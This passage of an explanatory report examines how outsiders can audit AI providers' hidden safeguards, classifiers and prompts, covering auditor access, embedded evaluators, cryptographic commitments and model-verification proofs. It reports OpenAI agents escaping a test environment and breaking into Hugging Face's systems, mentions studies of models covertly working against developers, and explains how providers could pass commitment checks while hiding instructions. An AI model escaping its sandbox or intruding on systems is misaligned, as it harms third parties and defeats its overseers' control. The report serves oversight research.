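| Public rules with a changelog | What the rules say and when they changed | The servers use the published text, and it is complete | Anthropic for its chat prompts, OpenAI for its Model Spec, xAI for Grok's prompts |
| Trigger and false-positive rates | How often a rule acts, and how often by mistake | The company's counting and labelling | Anthropic and OpenAI, as occasional figures |
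| Confidential access for an auditor | An outsider has read the rules and records | The auditor's skill and independence, and anything outside the agreed scope | Anthropic and OpenAI, within limits |
| The model without its safeguards | What the safeguards change as a whole | The two versions differ in nothing else | Anthropic and OpenAI, for selected testers |
| Technical proof of what ran | A particular calculation produced the answer | Everything outside the proof | Researchers, as a prototype |

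### What providers can publish

A notice that a safeguard acted is good evidence that it did, since a provider gains little by inventing one. A missing notice is harder to interpret. While Fable 5's safeguard on AI development operated without notifying users, an answer could have come from the full model or a weakened one. A missing notice is evidence that no safeguard acted only if the provider promises a notice for every kind of intervention.

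Public rules are most useful when old versions stay available. The Fable 5 system card, for example, has a changelog but no longer includes the original description of the silent safeguard. Providers that keep their classifier rules secret to prevent evasion could still publish the date of each change. An evaluator whose scores fell the same week would then know that the classifier change, rather than the model, might be the cause.

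Only the provider can draw a representative sample of real traffic and measure how often a rule is wrong. Suppose a classifier flags 0.5% of requests, and reviewers find that 160 of 400 randomly chosen flags were mistakes. The estimated share of mistaken flags is then 40%, give or take about 5 points, so the classifier wrongly flags about 0.2% of all requests, or 2,000 per million.

Outsiders cannot answer this question from the figures Anthropic and OpenAI have published. Anthropic's rates for Fable 5 combine correct and mistaken flags, and OpenAI measured the precision of its GPT-5.3-Codex monitor on deliberately difficult material. Even with better figures, outsiders could not easily check the labels, because the flagged requests contain other customers' data.

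### How much an auditor needs to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and activations, and the ability to fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers information about the system, such as source code, deployment details and internal test results.

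"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors who can only query a system cannot test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and can miss rare failures. A developer who knows the test questions can change the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Black-box access also prevents auditors from studying an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system, which makes it hard to tell which part caused a given behavior.

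White-box access alone would not solve that problem, because filters and added instructions are not in the weights. To explain why the assistant refused the password script, an auditor needs the prompt the server assembled, the classifier's score and the threshold that applied that day, all of which are outside-the-box information.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access helps auditors. They trained neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of a model's internal layers it could see. In one task, the auditor had to detect when a developer reported the model's response to a different input. A provider that silently rewrites a request does something similar. Access to the internal layers was decisive for this task.

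For estimating whether a model treated two groups equally, more queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access did. The models in both tasks were small classifiers, so the results may not apply to a commercial assistant. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company unwilling to open its model could offer auditors more queries instead. This has limits for hidden rules, because if a rule applies to every query, auditors cannot learn what the model would do without it by sending more queries to the same endpoint.

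*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum. Such access carries fewer risks than deeper access and tests the system as it behaves in practice. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since a necessary minimum can still be insufficient. Black-box tests are also useful for studying server-side rules because they test the system with every filter and instruction in place, including any the provider forgot to list for the auditor, unless the provider treats the auditor's account differently.

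The main objection to wider access is that secrets may leak. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) puts logs, along with model weights, in the category with the highest security risk. It also warns that withholding this material weakens an audit. A company cannot avoid this conflict by sharing only its policy documents, because an audit of server-side rules depends heavily on logs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

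Casper and colleagues reply that companies can limit these risks. Auditors could analyse the model through an API that does not let them copy the weights, or develop tests on a mock model and submit them to be run on the real one. They could also work on site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities, and sign confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

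*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes similar protections, including professional sanctions for auditors who mishandle sensitive information. In return, auditors would receive incident reports, meeting notes and records of decisions. These records could show why a company introduced a hidden rule, which auditors cannot establish by testing the model.

Auditors also have secrets to protect, such as their test questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes benchmarks that use secure computation to keep the questions private, and quotes Google DeepMind researchers who write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This privacy could help evaluators such as ARC Prize, and it would make a test harder for the provider to recognize. But an ordinary classifier needs access to a prompt to screen it, so a test of the deployed service would also have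 to run the classifier inside the protected computation.

### Confidential access in practice

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material to review, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'.

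On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced work that would include testing safeguards, but noted that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

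In October, Anthropic gave employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto their findings. METR may question the redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

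This access should be enough to find an undisclosed instruction or read a classifier's rules. But it excludes customer data, so METR would have difficulty checking whether the classifiers judged real requests correctly. It also excludes the model's architecture and legally privileged information. Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. Those in the lowest of its three tiers investigate narrow questions and need its approval to publish.

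A separate METR report in November found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company "redacted a lot" and accepts that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He argues that the redacted details could have helped competitors speed up.

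OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organizations. The details in this table come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Four months, and statements by employees need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
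| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a broader study of monitoring still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI says these initial assessments concern models during training and internal use. As described, none covers the filters and added instructions that apply to customers' requests. Mowshowitz also objects that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

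In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to speak to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which is a useful protection.

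Confidential access can therefore meet both concerns in principle. An auditor could establish whether any undisclosed instruction or silent safeguard affects customers, how often it acts and whether the notices are complete, then publish the answers without quoting any rules. But the audit's scope must include these questions, and the companies' announcements do not include them. Readers would also have to trust an auditor whom the company chose. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and AI companies, with possible conflicts of interest.

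### The model without its safeguards

Access to the model without its safeguards gives an auditor a baseline that outside tests of closed models lack. The auditor can send the same requests to both versions, but a consistent difference doesn't show which safeguard caused it. If a service uses an added instruction, a classifier and an adapter, the auditor has to switch each one on and off independently, which gives eight combinations to test.

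Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos comes close to this, but only approved organizations can use Mythos. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as further evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Outside assessors usually rely on the company to tell them which weights are running.

### A record that the provider cannot rewrite

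A cryptographic commitment lets a provider fix a record now and reveal it later. The provider combines the record *m* with a random value *r* and passes both through a hash function, which produces a short string:

*c* = Hash(*m* ‖ *r*)

In practice, nobody can work out *m* from *c*, and the provider cannot later produce a different record that gives the same *c*.

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes commitments for services that charge for work users cannot see. The researchers measured four OpenAI models and found 25 to 46 hidden reasoning tokens for every answer token. A dishonest provider could overstate the number of hidden tokens or substitute a cheaper model. Users cannot easily estimate the right number themselves. Neural networks that the researchers trained to predict the length of hidden reasoning chose the right range in only 22% to 44%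 of cases.

Their proposed audit framework has three layers:

1. **Execution.** The service generates tokens and calls other models and tools. The provider controls all of this.
2. **Commitment and recording.** When the task ends, the provider commits to a record of these operations, such as hashed reasoning and encrypted logs of calls.
3. **Audit and user verification.** An outside auditor checks the reported usage, model or tools against the commitments and sends the user a report.

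A Merkle tree lets the provider reveal one entry without the rest. The provider hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains, and publishes that value. If the record has 1,024 entries, the provider can later prove that a particular entry was in it by revealing that entry and ten hashes.

The proposal is about billing and quality, but a provider could also record the full prompt and each classifier decision. If a customer complained about a refusal, an auditor could then check that nobody had changed the record. However, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could add useless tokens before making the commitment and still pass the check. A hidden instruction would also pass, because a commitment proves only that the record has not changed, not that it was complete or that its contents were acceptable.

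### Proving which model ran

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, present a way to check that a provider ran the model it promised. Proving every answer would cost far too much, so the auditor checks a small random subset:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the full-precision version of its model.
2. For every request, the server records the model's scores for the possible next tokens and returns a commitment to this record with the answer.
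3. The auditor sends requests that look like an ordinary customer's. Only after receiving an answer does the auditor reveal its identity and demand a proof.
4. The server reruns the request on the committed model, makes it follow the same token choices and measures how far the recorded scores are from the new ones.
5. The server proves these distances through verifiable computation, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs.
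6. The auditor flags the answer if too many of the distances are large.

Even a rerun of the same model does not match exactly, because of small rounding differences. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no overlap. For Llama 3 70B, the distance was above 0.1 at 0.017% of steps when the server ran the unmodified model, 1.7% when it compressed the model to a less precise number format, and 11% when it substituted Llama 3 8B.

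The tests used 1,500 questions from three collections. The ranges below cover the results on each collection.

| Promised model | What the server ran | Share of answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | A compressed version | 5.3% to 9.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | 42% to 99% |
| Qwen3 32B | A compressed version | 1.3% to 3.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 14B | 96% to 97% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | A compressed version | 2.0% to 5.0% |
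| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | A compressed version | 3.0% to 10.3% |

A low detection rate can be enough because the auditor repeats the check. Suppose a server cheats on 10% of requests and the method flags 1% of those. An auditor who checks 3,000 requests a day would expect three flags. Guo and colleagues reject a server after four or more flags in a day, which would happen on about 35% of days. The server's chance of avoiding rejection for 30 days is about two in a million.

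No honest answer in the tests triggered a flag, but the tests were too small to measure a very low false-positive rate. Guo and colleagues instead used a statistical model of extreme values and estimated the rate at less than 1 in 100,000.

Keeping the records reduced the number of tokens the server could process by 0.3% to 1.0%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original answer. At the slower rate, 3,000 proofs take as long as 2.7 million ordinary answers, a small share of the work for a service that handles billions of requests a day. The prototype's proofs run in a protected area of a processor, so the auditor also has to trust that hardware.

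A proof of which model ran does not rule out a filter or an added instruction unless the proof covers those too. IMMACULATE is designed to catch providers that cheat to save money or overcharge, and it does not discuss safety rules. A classifier that reads a request and lets it through does not change the main model's computation, and if the classifier blocks the request before the model starts, there is no computation to prove.

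The proof uses the auditor's prompt as its input, so if the provider secretly added instructions, the distances would probably be large. But a service that added only today's date might also fail the check, so a practical version would have to let the provider include its own text. If that text stayed private, the proof could pass regardless of what the text contained.

A steering vector or an adapter changes the model's calculation, so the method might detect one that acted often. It would be poor at detecting a rule that affected only 0.03% of requests, the share Anthropic estimated for Fable 5's silent safeguard. Even if the method flagged every altered answer, 3,000 audits a day would find about one a day, and four or more on only about 1.3% of days.

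A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can produce a signed statement of which code it ran, could cover more of the service. That code could include the classifiers and the step that assembles the prompt. Sun and colleagues put the slowdown at under 3%, while Guo and colleagues cite about 20% on Nvidia's H100 chips. The signed statement would identify the rules but would not show whether they were reasonable. An auditor would still have to read the rules in confidence, and signed statements could then show that the servers were still using them.

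### What the law requires

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Neither article mentions filters or hidden prompts. The power to demand further information probably covers them, but only where they are relevant to a duty in the Act.

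Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, as Anthropic and OpenAI have, agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report includes the system prompt, the topics the model should refuse and the safety measures in place, which may include input and output filters. The report goes to the regulator, so customers may never see these details.

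In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, and California adopted a law on AI auditors in 2026. An audit could confirm that a company follows its safety procedures without examining any of the instructions it adds to prompts, so the laws' effect on server-side rules will depend on what auditors must inspect.

California's SB 53 already requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. Goyal and colleagues note that the law's definition of these incidents centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger the duty to report. A hidden rule that merely weakened a customer's code would be even less likely to trigger it.

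Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies voluntarily pledged at the White House in September 2026 to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its embedded assessments support this pledge. OpenAI also cooperates voluntarily with government testers, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*.
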